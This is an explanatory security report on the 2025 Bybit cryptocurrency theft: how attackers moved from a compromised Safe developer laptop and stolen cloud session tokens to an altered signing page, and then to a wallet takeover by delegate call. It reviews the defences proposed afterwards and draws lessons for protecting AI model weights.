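# The 2025 Bybit theft through a compromised wallet-software developer workstation, and what it implies for protecting AI model weights

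## What was stolen and how the wallet was meant to protect it

On 21 February 2025, hackers working for North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Most of it was ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Customers tend to use such an exchange as an informal bank, where they deposit and trade digital currency and rely on the company to keep it safe. The Bybit theft was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until 29 October 2026, when thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest exchange. The FBI blames the same North Korean group for both, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026).

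The Bybit theft happened during a routine transfer of ether out of a long-term storage wallet. Bybit did not let any one person make such a transfer alone, so the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve it. According to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, Zhou logged on from his home in Singapore, followed a link to the transfer and approved it. Thirty minutes later, Bybit's chief financial officer called to tell him that all of the ether was gone. In a notice the same day, Bybit (2025) said that it had detected the theft at about 12:30 UTC and assured customers that the thieves had reached only this one wallet.

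### The sums

The thieves took ether and three kinds of staked-ether token. FXStreet (2025), using figures from the blockchain analysis firm Nansen, listed 401,347 ether, worth about $1.12 billion, along with about $253 million in stETH (90,376 tokens), $44 million in cmETH (15,000 tokens) and $23 million in mETH (8,000 tokens). Owners of ether can stake it, which means locking it up to help run the Ethereum network in exchange for a return. A staked-ether token is a tradable claim on the locked ether, so its price stays close to ether's own.

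Those dollar values add up to $1.44 billion. Coinspeaker's *Bybit's Ethereum Cold Wallet Hacked in $1.46B Breach* lists the same four amounts and values but gives a total of nearly $1.46 billion, a figure that Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* also uses. Bybit wrote "over $1.5 billion". The totals probably differ because the price of ether can move by several percent in a day. The thieves took about 514,700 tokens, worth $1.44 billion at $2,800 apiece and $1.5 billion at $2,915. Two months later, in a post that ForkLog reproduced, Zhou gave a total of $1.4 billion and "around 500k ETH". He may also have left out the 15,000 cmETH, which Bybit had recovered by then.

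### Keys, signatures and wallets

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. *RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tracing laundered cryptocurrency, explains that every transfer becomes a permanent public record that shows addresses but no names. Each ordinary address has a private key, a long secret number. Software combines the key with a message to compute a signature, a second number that anyone can check against the address without learning the key. Changing even one character of the message makes the signature invalid. The network carries out any transfer with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can move the money, and no bank can reverse a mistake.

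A signature shows which key approved which data, but it is not evidence that the key's owner understood the data. Much of the later argument about Bybit depends on this distinction.

CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* makes the usual distinction between a cold wallet, which protects its private keys by keeping them offline, and a hot wallet, which keeps them on a server connected to the internet. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds a warm wallet, which is online but has more safeguards than a hot one. It describes the transfer of 21 February as a move from cold to warm, while Bybit's own notice describes it as cold to hot. Either way, the exchange was refilling the wallet from which it pays customers. Some dispute that the wallet it drew from was cold.

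People who sign for a cold wallet often use a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key. A computer sends it a message, the owner presses a button, and the device sends back a signature. The key never leaves the device, so malicious software on the computer cannot copy it.

The other way to protect funds is to require several keys. On Ethereum this takes a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold money and runs as written whenever someone sends it a transaction. A multisignature wallet is a smart contract that stores a list of approved signers and a threshold, and releases funds only when enough of those signers have signed the same instruction. Bybit's threshold was three. A thief who stole one or two keys could not move the funds, and neither could a dishonest executive acting alone. CSIS describes the purpose as protection against a single point of failure.

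Bybit used free wallet software from a company called Safe. Safe supplies the wallet contract, which is stored on the blockchain, and the signing interface, an ordinary web page where signers read a proposed transaction and send it to their hardware wallets. The page is hosted on rented cloud servers, and Safe's staff can change it.

Charles Guillemet, an executive at the French security firm Ledger, told the Times that Safe suited hobbyists better than companies holding billions in deposits, though Ledger sells a competing system. Safe's chief product officer, Rahul Rumalla, answered that some of the largest organisations in the field keep their treasuries in it. CSIS, citing the Times, writes that Bybit kept using Safe even though it knew the software did not work with another of its security services.

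### How a normal transfer works

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, describes how a transfer normally passes through Safe.

1. One signer opens the signing interface and enters a transfer, for example an amount of ether and the address of the exchange's hot wallet. The page turns the entry into a message in a fixed format.
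2. The page passes the message to that signer's hardware wallet. The signer presses the button and the device returns a signature. Proposing a transfer and signing it first are thus one act.
3. The page uploads the message and the signature to Safe's server, which stores them and shows the other signers that a transaction is waiting.
4. The second and third signers open the same web page on their own computers, read what it displays, and sign with their own devices.
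5. Once three signatures exist, someone sends the message and the signatures to Ethereum. The wallet contract compares each signature with the message and with its list of signers. If three fit, it carries out the instruction.

Everything up to the fifth step takes place off the blockchain, on Safe's server and the signers' machines. The contract receives only the finished message and its signatures, with no record of what anyone saw on a screen. It also doesn't restrict who may submit them. Rivas and colleagues note that the attackers submitted them themselves on 21 February. The contract found three valid signatures and, as designed, carried out the signed instruction, which replaced the wallet's program with one the thieves controlled.

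### Nineteen days in February

The intrusion began on the laptop of one developer at Safe. Safe and Mandiant, the Google-owned forensic firm it had hired, published an outline of the intrusion, which The Hacker News reported in *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The security company Elastic later compiled a chronology from the published investigations.

| Date (2025) | Event | Source |
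| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February | The attackers register a web domain from which to control their malicious software | Elastic |
| 4 February | A Safe developer runs a malicious program, and the attackers gain control of the laptop | The Hacker News |
| 5 February | The attackers enter Safe's account at Amazon's cloud service | Elastic |
| 21 February | Three Bybit signers approve the altered transaction, and the attackers empty the wallet | Rivas and colleagues |

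The attackers first reached Safe's cloud account sixteen days before they took the money. Until the day of the theft, no Safe customer had lost anything that would have raised an alarm.

### Who did it

The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the theft five days later. *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to activity the bureau calls TraderTraitor and includes a request that exchanges block 51 Ethereum addresses tied to the stolen funds. It offers no technical evidence, so the public case for the attribution comes from other sources.

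Rivas and colleagues credit ZachXBT, a pseudonymous independent investigator, with tying the movements of the stolen funds to the Lazarus Group, the common press name for North Korea's hackers. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, the blockchain security firm SlowMist found that a web domain registered a month before the one used against Safe, with almost the same name, was already a known marker of North Korean operations. The same article mentions that the intruders' connections to Safe's cloud account carried a Kali Linux label, though that is thin evidence by itself because security testers everywhere use Kali.

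Mandiant, which examined the breach at Safe directly, identified the intruders as UNC4899, a group it already tracked and considers the same as TraderTraitor. The money trail and the intrusion are separate evidence pointing to North Korea, so the attribution is fairly solid even without the FBI's own file. "Lazarus" is a looser term, which the Wilson Center describes as an umbrella for several teams in North Korea's foreign intelligence service, the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The center places TraderTraitor within that service's 3rd Bureau.

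The group has continued to steal cryptocurrency. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, five of which, including those from Binance and Bybit, account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. Binance also first blamed its theft on an engineer's compromised laptop, Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Binance has since found other points of entry.

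### What became of the money

Nansen reports that the thieves sent everything to one wallet, spread it over more than 40 others, swapped the staked tokens for plain ether, and then moved the ether on in lots of $27 million. According to CSIS, they laundered at least $160 million in the first 48 hours. Zhou's figures, cited by the Wilson Center, indicate that they had converted 86.29% of the stolen ether into bitcoin by 20 March 2025.

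Both ledgers are public, so conversion alone does not hide money. To hide it, the thieves used mixers, which pool many people's coins and pay them out again so that an observer cannot match deposits to withdrawals, and person-to-person dealers, who buy coins outside any exchange. On 21 April 2025 Zhou reported that 68.57% of the funds remained traceable, 27.59% had "gone dark" and 3.84% were frozen.

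Most of the traceable money has still not been recovered or frozen. In August 2026, eighteen months after the theft, Bybit (2026) reported that about $48.4 million had been recovered and about $30.5 million frozen, across more than 28 exchanges and custodians. Together, these sums are roughly 5% of the loss. Unlock Blockchain reported that the team behind the mETH and cmETH tokens retrieved the 15,000 stolen cmETH, worth about $43 million, soon after the theft. If Bybit's total includes those tokens, only about $5 million has been recovered since.

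The type of asset probably explains much of this. A token's issuer can intervene, but ether and bitcoin have no issuer. The Binance theft shows the same divide on a larger scale. TRM Labs reports that issuers of dollar-backed tokens and one blockchain's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion, while the $2.4 billion the thieves still hold is in assets that nobody can freeze.

Bybit also sued North Korea, the Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Lazarus Group in Washington, and won a preliminary injunction against the unnamed people who hold or move identified stolen funds. German authorities have dismantled eXch, an exchange that had let the thieves swap coins over Bybit's objections. German and Swiss authorities later disrupted the mixing service Cryptomixer.

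How much North Korea gained is unknown. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually sells its stolen coins immediately to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If it did so here, the buyers took on the risk that the coins would be frozen, and people tracing the coins on the blockchain are seeing the launderers' transactions.

Bybit's customers kept their money. The exchange borrowed from other firms, including its rival Bitget, which lent 40,000 ether without interest or collateral. Zhou said Bybit processed all withdrawals within 12 hours. It then replaced the missing ether through loans, large deposits and other means.

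### The question for model weights

An AI model's weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid to train it. Two safeguards for this file resemble the ones Bybit relied on. An air gap means the protected system has no network connection to other systems, which corresponds to Bybit's offline wallet. Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve an action, which corresponds to Bybit's three signers. The thieves got past Bybit's versions of both by compromising one developer's workstation at a supplier, without stealing a signer's key or breaking the wallet's approval rule. Unlike stolen cryptocurrency, a stolen copy of the weights leaves the original in place, appears on no public ledger, and cannot be frozen by an exchange.

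## From a developer's laptop to the signing page

At about 08:55 UTC on 4 February 2025, a developer at Safe ran a stock-market simulator on a Mac. The simulator came as a Docker project, so it ran in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs. The simulator connected to the attackers' web domain, and from then on they controlled the laptop. The clock times here and below come from *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution* (2025), the security vendor Netlas' compilation of the forensic reports. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, Safe described the developer as "one of the very few personnel that had higher access".

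Safe has not explained how the attackers persuaded the developer to run the simulator. Investigators found some of its files in the laptop's downloads folder, which suggests that somebody persuaded the developer to download it. That would fit two of the group's other intrusions, which Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) describes at unnamed organisations between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. In each, the hackers offered an employee freelance programming work, over Telegram in one case and LinkedIn in the other, and then got the employee to run a malicious Docker container. They kept talking to one victim throughout the intrusion and asked about the workstation and the cloud systems.

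Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a laboratory re-enactment of the theft, gives the best description of what such a program does. Elastic used malware that Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, had recovered from the same group's other operations. The program in those samples did fetch share prices, but under certain conditions the attackers' server sent back harmful data instead, and a flaw in how the program read that data let the data run as code. The container also gave the attackers some cover, because Apple's monitoring framework cannot observe activity inside containers. Security tools therefore detect only Docker, a trusted program, reading files on the laptop, as it does every day on many developers' machines.

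### A login that had already happened

At 08:36 UTC the next morning, the attackers entered Safe's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud service that hosted the signing interface. They did not need the developer's password or the second device the developer used to log in.

Multi-factor authentication means proving who you are in at least two ways, usually with a password and a code from a separate device. Doing this for every command would be impractical, so a cloud service does it once and then issues a session token. Elastic explains that on AWS, the developer's tools typically save the token and a temporary key on the laptop and use both for each request. AWS checks that these credentials are genuine and have not expired, but it doesn't check again who is sending them, so copied credentials work as well as the originals.

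Safe required developers to log in again every 12 hours, according to CryptoSlate. This limit works well against a thief who copies a token once and leaves, but these attackers still had malware running on the laptop, so they could take a new token each time the developer logged in. They first used the AWS account almost 24 hours after the infection. If the 12-hour rule held, any token on the laptop at the time of infection had expired by then, so the attackers must have used one that the developer obtained later.

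The attackers worked during the developer's hours, probably for two reasons. The Hacker News reports that they matched their activity to the developer's schedule to avoid notice, and heise's *Billion-dollar coup* says they could act only during live sessions.

On the first day, at 14:06 UTC on 5 February, the attackers tried to register their own login device on the developer's account. This would have let them open new sessions at any hour, even after the developer had wiped the laptop. The attempt failed, and the published findings don't give the reason.

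Elastic's initial explanation is that AWS refuses such changes from a session that did not begin with multi-factor authentication. But in a laboratory test, Elastic stole a token from a session that had begun with multi-factor authentication, tried to add a device, and still failed. It could not tell whether another safeguard had intervened or whether it had reproduced the situation incorrectly.

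One of the two intrusions in Google Cloud's report suggests a better answer. The victim also used AWS, and the hackers started with long-term access keys found on an employee's machine. The victim's rules allowed sensitive actions only with temporary credentials, and nobody could obtain those without a registered login device. The hackers could not register one, because enrolling a new device required confirmation from an existing one. They then seem to have stolen the employee's session cookies, the browser's form of session tokens, and used them to replace JavaScript files, which run in the browser of anyone who visits the page. The victim lost several million dollars, far too little for this to be the Bybit case. But the two attacks are similar enough that a comparable enrolment rule at Safe is the most likely reason for the failure on 5 February.

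If so, adding a login device to the AWS account required fresh proof from hardware that the attackers didn't have, while replacing the code of a page that protected billions of dollars required only a valid session. Requiring fresh proof for the code change too might have delayed the attackers, at least until they found a way to trick the developer into supplying it.

Elastic recommends tokens that last an hour or less. These would have made the attackers return to the laptop more often, giving someone more chances to notice, but would not have locked them out. Google Cloud points to device-bound session credentials, which tie a session to a key that stays on one machine, so that a copied token fails anywhere else. The attackers connected through a commercial VPN from their own computer, which this measure would have prevented. They could still have sent their commands through the developer's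 laptop, but that is slower and leaves more traces. A cheaper measure is an alarm, such as Elastic's detection rule for a single token that appears at several network addresses within a short time. The attackers' use of the stolen token alongside the developer's own work might well have set it off.

### How a served page can differ from its source code

From 5 to 17 February the attackers explored Safe's AWS account. Very little is public about these twelve days. At 03:22 UTC on 17 February there was traffic between the account and the attackers' control server. Elastic says the attackers may have taken over one of the servers Safe rented from AWS, which would have given them access without the developer's logins. At 15:29 UTC on 19 February, they replaced a file that the signing interface used.

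The path Safe's code takes from developers to users helps explain why nobody at Safe noticed. Safe's programmers keep their source code on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, and Safe's code there is public. A build program bundles and compresses it into JavaScript files that are hard for a person to read, and the browser runs these files instead of the source code. The release process uploads the files to a storage area at AWS, which sends them to anyone who opens the page.

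The attackers changed a file at the end of this chain and left the source code on GitHub untouched, so colleagues reviewing the source would have found nothing wrong. The altered file came from Safe's own storage, so the web address was correct and the encrypted connection was genuine. The user's browser therefore would not have shown a warning either.

Safe could therefore truthfully stress, in a statement a week after the theft, that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in its smart contracts or source code (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). It had been less careful on the night of the theft, when it announced that its logs showed no unauthorised access to its infrastructure. The lack of an alert was weak evidence if nobody had set one up for changes to these files.

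The new code acted only when a transaction came from one of two addresses. One was Bybit's wallet, and the other probably belonged to the attackers, perhaps for testing. When Bybit's signers used the page, the code swapped the transaction they meant to sign for another. Safe's other customers used the page for almost 47 hours without harm.

Bybit's altered transaction took effect at 14:13:35 UTC on 21 February. Clean files began to replace the altered ones 98 seconds later, and the 400,000 ether left the wallet about a minute after that. The attackers could therefore still write to Safe's storage on the day of the theft, and they restored the page before they took most of the money. (In a notice that day, Bybit said it discovered the theft at about 12:30 UTC, which can't be right because the transaction had not yet happened.)

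### Peer review at Safe

Safe required peer review before the theft, according to the list of existing security measures in its preliminary report of 6 March 2025. CryptoSlate's summary of the list includes privileged access for only a few developers, separation of source code from infrastructure management, and multiple peer reviews before any change to production, the live system that customers use. heise, which states explicitly that these measures predate the attack, mentions several "four-eye checks" on product changes and regular audits with outside experts.

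Critics had given a different account a week earlier, and CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports several of their objections. Mudit Gupta, the chief information security officer at Polygon Labs, objected that a single developer was allowed to change Safe's production website, and asked why nobody monitored the files for changes. Jameson Lopp, the chief security officer at the wallet company Casa, said that no developer should have production keys on a personal machine and that deploying code to production should require peer review and several employees.

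Safe's list and Gupta's complaint can both be correct. The review rule may have covered only the normal route, from source code through the build to a release, while one valid session was enough to change files in the storage area directly. In that case, no colleague would have been asked to approve the new file. One user on X asked Safe's Rahul Rumalla how the code had got in if colleagues had to check every change. Rumalla answered that the attackers had "maneuvered and orchestrated" their way around the precautions, which does not explain how they did it.

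Gupta may have been wrong that Safe gave this developer the power to overwrite the signing page. *A Safe native solution to the Bybit hack*, published by Ackee, a firm that has audited Safe's contracts, relays a chronology from the newsletter BlockThreat in which the stolen session did not at first allow changes to the page. In that account, the attackers then spent two weeks imitating the developer's working pattern and probing AWS for weaknesses. If BlockThreat is right, they found a way to turn the developer's access into the power to overwrite the page. A chain of small weaknesses is much harder to find than an excessive permission, which is easy to remove once somebody looks for it. Safe has not described such a chain. In either case, the storage accepted the change without a second person's approval.

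### Who saw what

Four groups of investigators worked from different material, and news accounts tend to merge their findings.

| Finding | Evidence | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The simulator contacted the attackers' domain on 4 February | Files left on the developer's laptop | heise |
| The attackers used the developer's AWS account from 5 February | VPN addresses and software labels on the connections | The Hacker News |
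| The file changed on 19 February | Two archived copies from that day, one clean and one altered | Netlas |
| Bybit's signers loaded the altered file | Browser caches on all the machines used for signing | The Block |
| The attackers gained the power to change the file | Nothing public | None |

Bybit hired two firms, Verichains and Sygnia, to investigate from its side. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia found the altered file in the browser caches of every computer used in the signing, and no sign of an intrusion into Bybit's own systems. Verichains examined the signers' machines and an archived copy of the file. *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* (Richardson, 2025) quotes its conclusion that Safe's AWS account or access key had probably been leaked or compromised.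 Verichains had not examined Safe's systems, but the inference was sound, because someone must have had the means to change the file in Safe's storage.

The security firm SlowMist had no access to either company and used public records. Its researchers, 23pds and Thinking, compared scans of Safe's site from recent months and found that only one file had changed. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, stored the altered version at 17:29 UTC on 19 February, two hours after the attackers put it in place. An earlier copy from the same day was unaltered. Anyone can check these copies, so they are the firmest evidence about what changed and when. They also show that heise is wrong to date the change to 17 February.

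Only Safe and Mandiant could examine the laptop and the AWS account. The attackers had already removed their malware, so investigators cannot say for certain which program followed the simulator or which files it copied. The attackers had also cleared the laptop's command history, one of the plainest records of what they did on the machine. Some cloud records must have survived, because Safe's report gives the VPN addresses and software labels of connections to the AWS account. Much of what outsiders don't know about 5 to 17 February may therefore be in Safe's unpublished files. Rumalla declined to say whether the laptop belonged to the developer or to the company, citing the employee's privacy.

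Unlike the four investigations, Elastic's work was a re-enactment. Its engineers built a small website on AWS, created a developer account with deliberately broad permissions, infected a Mac, stole the session token and replaced the site's code with a version that redirected payments. All of this worked, so the steps in the published accounts can work in sequence. But the account could overwrite the site because Elastic had given it permission to do so, and the exercise cannot show whether Safe's developer had that permission.

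Elastic's list of assumptions is the best inventory of what remains unknown. Elastic does not know what the attackers told the developer, which malware they installed after the simulator, what permissions the developer had, or how the developer obtained and stored the tokens. It also does not know how Safe moved code into production, or whether the attackers rebuilt the whole application or overwrote one file, though SlowMist's comparison suggests they overwrote one file. Elastic contradicts itself about the twelve days of exploration. In its chronology, it says the attackers probably listed the account's roles and storage areas, but in its section on remedies, it says they ignored roles and went quickly to storage.

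Safe promised a full post-mortem once the investigation was over, but does not seem to have published one. Its update of 26 February blamed a compromised developer machine. Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of Binance, complained of the update's "vague language" and asked how the attackers had hacked the machine. Safe's March report answered part of his question, but it was preliminary. Sygnia published again on 16 March, and the full title of its *Bybit* (2025) still ends in "What We Know So Far". In August 2025 Netlas was still relying on Safe's preliminary report for the start of the intrusion.

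### Taking production away from one laptop

Elastic, much like Lopp, advises that developers should not be able to write directly to production storage and that only an automated release process should upload files there. If Safe's developer had standing write access, removing it would have blocked the shortest path from the laptop to the signing page. If BlockThreat's version is correct, the developer did not have that access, and Safe would have needed to fix whatever other weakness the attackers used.

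Automation also creates a new target. In *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, the security researcher Adnan Khan examined Safe's public release setup on GitHub in the days after the theft. GitHub ran Safe's builds automatically and logged in to AWS to upload the results. Khan found that test versions and production releases used the same AWS role, and so had the same permissions. Code that ran in a test build could therefore reach the area where Safe prepared its releases. Release builds also reused stored files from earlier builds, which an intruder could tamper with. Any Safe developer, or anyone with a developer's GitHub credentials, could have slipped malicious code into a release whose source code was clean. Khan acknowledged that there might be more checks between the preparation area and the live site, and he found no evidence that the thieves had used GitHub.

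In a similar attack, someone stole a developer's GitHub token and used the trust between GitHub and AWS to create a new administrator account in the victim's cloud (Fixed Intel, summarising Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, 2026). So a company that moves production access from its developers to a release process has to protect that process at least as well as it would protect the developers' own access.

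Khan proposes a separate role for production releases that no other process can use, with a second person approving each release. This applies multi-party authorization to deployment. It would have stopped the change of 19 February if AWS had refused every other way of writing to the storage, including a direct upload by a privileged employee, but not if the rule had covered only the GitHub route.

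Someone must also be able to change the rule, and that person becomes the next target. In the other intrusion that Google Cloud describes, at a customer of its own cloud, multi-factor authentication blocked the hackers several times. They then discovered that their stolen account had administrator rights, so they switched the requirement off, got into the systems they wanted and switched it back on to avoid detection. A two-person rule that one administrator can suspend has the same weakness. In *The Safe{Wallet}/Bybit incident report and mitigation strategies*, Distrust, a security firm that designs systems of this sort, argues that hardening a release process only shifts the risk, because there is almost always one "super-admin" with power over everything. Its designs assume that attackers have already compromised at least one member of the production team.

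### Checking the files themselves

The other remedies leave aside who may change a file and look at whether the file is the right one.

On 26 February 2025 Safe began publishing a signed record with each release, linking the finished files to the source code they came from. Khan called this a step in the right direction but described a way around it. An attacker who controls the release process can have it sign a record for a clean build and then upload different files. Khan suggested splitting the process in two. The first part builds and signs the files, and the second checks the signature and uploads those same files without rebuilding them.

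Even a signed release would not have helped on 19 February if nobody checked the files again after the upload. The attackers could have left the signed release where it was and overwritten one file in storage, without forging anything. A signature protects users only if a person or program checks it against the files the server sends them.

Reproducible builds let outsiders make that comparison, because the same source code always yields exactly the same files. Anyone can build the page and compare the result with the files that Safe serves. Distrust wants several engineers to do this on computers with different chips and operating systems, so that one infected machine or build tool cannot corrupt every copy. In February 2025 a much simpler check would have been enough. A program that compared the files in storage with those of the last release every few minutes would have found the altered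 file almost two days before the theft. Nobody checked the copy that the Wayback Machine held for nearly all of that time.

An attacker who controlled the servers that deliver the page could defeat public comparison by sending the altered file only to Bybit's signers and a clean one to everyone else. These attackers instead sent the same altered file to everyone and relied on its code to single out Bybit.

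A check in the user's own browser avoids this. With subresource integrity, a web page lists a fingerprint for each script, and the browser refuses to run a script that doesn't match. Yu Xian, SlowMist's founder, told CryptoSlate that this "small security detail" would have made the attack impossible even with the JavaScript file altered. Rivas and colleagues point out, however, that such a check helps only if the attackers cannot also change the page that contains the fingerprints. Yu Xian is right about the attack as it happened, since SlowMist found just one changed file. But Safe's page and its scripts seem to have been in the same storage, so the attackers, who had spent two weeks inside the account, could probably have updated the script's fingerprint too with little extra work.

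The fingerprints need to come from somewhere the attackers cannot alter them. One of Distrust's two designs uses a secure enclave, an isolated part of a server whose hardware can produce cryptographic evidence, called attestation, of exactly which software is running there. The whole signing page would run inside the enclave. One engineer would deploy each new version, and a second would independently verify that it matches the source code. On a user's first visit, the browser would save a small program with the keys for checking the attestation, and use them on every later visit. Files altered in cloud storage would then fail the check. The user would still have to get a genuine page the first time, and Distrust concedes that attackers could still exploit flaws in the browser or the operating system. Its tools for this design were also unfinished.

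Distrust's other design removes the web page from signing. Administrators sign on laptops that have never been connected to the internet and have no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth hardware. The signing program is one that several engineers have each built and signed after comparing their builds. Administrators check the whole operation on the offline laptop before anyone signs it. An intruder in Safe's AWS account could still have sent Bybit's executives a false transaction, but could not have changed how the offline program displayed it. Distrust considers this design the easier of the two to add to an existing system, but expects either to take between a few weeks and several years, depending on the organisation.

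## What the signers saw and what they signed

The altered file sat in Safe's storage for almost two days while the attackers waited for Bybit's next transfer, which they could expect soon. Ben Zhou said in a livestream that Bybit topped up its hot wallet every two or three weeks, whenever the balance fell to a set level, according to a summary by CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site. Bybit had made one such transfer on 3 February.

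### The swap

Rivas and colleagues published the altered part of the file. When a Bybit signer was about to approve a transfer, it worked as follows.

1. The code checked that the transaction came from Bybit's wallet and was of the ordinary type. It let everything else through unchanged.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer the signer meant to approve.
3. It overwrote the recipient, the amount and several other fields with the attackers' values, and sent the result to the signer's hardware wallet.
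4. The signer pressed the button, and the device returned a signature on the attackers' transaction.
5. The code put the saved transfer back, attached the new signature to it, and let the page carry on. If the signer refused, the code put the saved transfer back too, so a refusal left no trace on the page.

This happened on each signer's computer in turn. The first signer's page uploaded the intended transfer to Safe's server with a signature for a different transaction. The second and third signers opened what looked like the same transfer, and the code made the same swap. All three signatures were valid for the attackers' transaction, not the transfer on the screen.

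Part of this account is inference, since Safe's server no longer answers requests for Bybit's transaction history and Rivas and colleagues had to work from the code. They reasoned that the server must have accepted a transfer with a signature that did not match it, because otherwise the second and third signers would have seen the attackers' transaction on the page. After the theft, Safe added a check that rejects such mismatches, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that it works. The check would have stopped this version of the attack, but probably not one in which the attackers uploaded their own transaction and used their control of the page to display the expected transfer instead.

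The attackers restored the clean file so quickly that an executive who reloaded the page later that evening would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Two transactions side by side

De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines (2025), in *The Bybit/Safe Hack*, list the fields of both the 3 February transfer and the 21 February transaction. They work for Dfns, which sells a competing wallet service, but the figures are on the public blockchain. The 3 February transfer was made the day before the attackers infected the Safe developer's laptop, so it shows what a normal transfer looked like.

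| Field | 3 February | 21 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Bybit's hot wallet | A contract belonging to the attackers |
| Amount | 30,000 ether | 0 |
| Data | Empty | An instruction named "transfer", with the address of a second contract belonging to the attackers and the number 0 |
| Operation type | 0 (ordinary call) | 1 (delegate call) |
| Allowance for computing work | 45,745 units | 45,746 units |
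| Fee and refund fields | Zero | Zero |

The 3 February transaction is a plain payment, with a recipient, an amount and no further instructions. In the 21 February transaction, which makes no payment, the "recipient" supplies code for the wallet to run, and the data field specifies which part of that code to run.

The attackers had put both of their contracts on the blockchain on 18 February, the day before they altered the page, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. They chose the name "transfer" carefully. Ethereum identifies an instruction by a short code computed from its name and the types of its inputs. The usual instruction for moving a token is also called "transfer" and also takes an address and a number, so it has the same code as the attackers' instruction. Software that recognises the code would label the attackers' instruction as a token transfer. CertiK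 points out that an instruction named "upgrade" could have raised suspicion.

Sources disagree about how much ether the page displayed on 21 February. De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines give 30,000, while CriptoNoticias quotes Zhou as saying about 13,000. Zhou saw the screen, so his figure is probably more accurate, and the 30,000 may be the amount from 3 February.

### How one message replaced the wallet's program

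A smart contract's code normally cannot change once it is on the blockchain. Safe makes updates possible by splitting each wallet into two contracts, as BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) describes. The first, called the proxy, holds the money and the wallet's stored data. The second holds the program, including the part that checks signatures. The first entry in the proxy's stored data is the program's address, so changing that entry gives the wallet a new program.

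The proxy runs the program by delegate call. When one contract makes an ordinary call to another, the second contract's code works on its own stored data. In a delegate call, that code works on the first contract's stored data instead, and can change it.

Safe's program also lets the signers order a delegate call to any other contract, and the attackers used this feature.

1. They sent their transaction and the three signatures to Bybit's proxy, which ran Safe's program as usual.
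2. Safe's program checked the signatures and found them valid.
3. Because the operation type was 1, it ran the attackers' "transfer" instruction as a delegate call.
4. That instruction wrote the address of the attackers' second contract into the first entry of the stored data. In an ordinary call, it would have changed only the attackers' own contract and done Bybit no harm. In a delegate call, it changed Bybit's wallet.

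From then on the wallet ran the attackers' program, which could send out everything the wallet held without checking signatures. BlockSec counts five withdrawals: one for the ether, three for the staked tokens and one for 90 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar. Bybit's three-signature threshold was still in the stored data, but the new program never read it.

The three signatures needed to make a payment were also enough to remove the signature requirement. BlockSec recommends protecting upgrades with a waiting period, a second confirmation or an independent guardian. Even a few hours' wait might have saved the money, because Bybit would have noticed that its top-up had not arrived. But the waiting period would have had to cover delegate calls as well as Safe's official upgrade method, because the attackers overwrote the entry directly.

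Rivas and colleagues go further and argue that Bybit should not have used such a flexible wallet at all. Bybit needed to send ether and tokens. A contract built for only those two jobs would have had no delegate call to arbitrary contracts, and its messages would have been simple enough for a hardware wallet to display in plain terms.

### "What you see is what you sign"

People who design signature systems have a rule for this, "what you see is what you sign". Under this rule, the signature must be valid and the person with the key must have seen the signed data in a form they could understand. The rule is older than cryptocurrency, and the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen used the phrase, with a question mark, as the title of a 1998 paper on electronic signatures.

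European payment law has a related requirement called dynamic linking. As Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) explain in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, the code that approves an electronic payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and must stop working if either changes. Bybit's signatures were at least as strict, since each was valid for exactly one transaction, but that transaction did not match what the executives had read.

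Each executive had two displays. The signing interface was easy to read but showed a false transfer. The Ledger hardware wallet received the true transaction but did not display it in a form that an executive could readily understand. Zhou, who signed last, said that he had checked the web address, which was Safe's. According to CriptoNoticias, he also said that the Ledger's screen showed a block of code instead of a clear destination, and that he checked it "not completely in detail". But CertiK, summarizing the livestream, wrote that he did not verify the data on the device before signing. Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on their devices.

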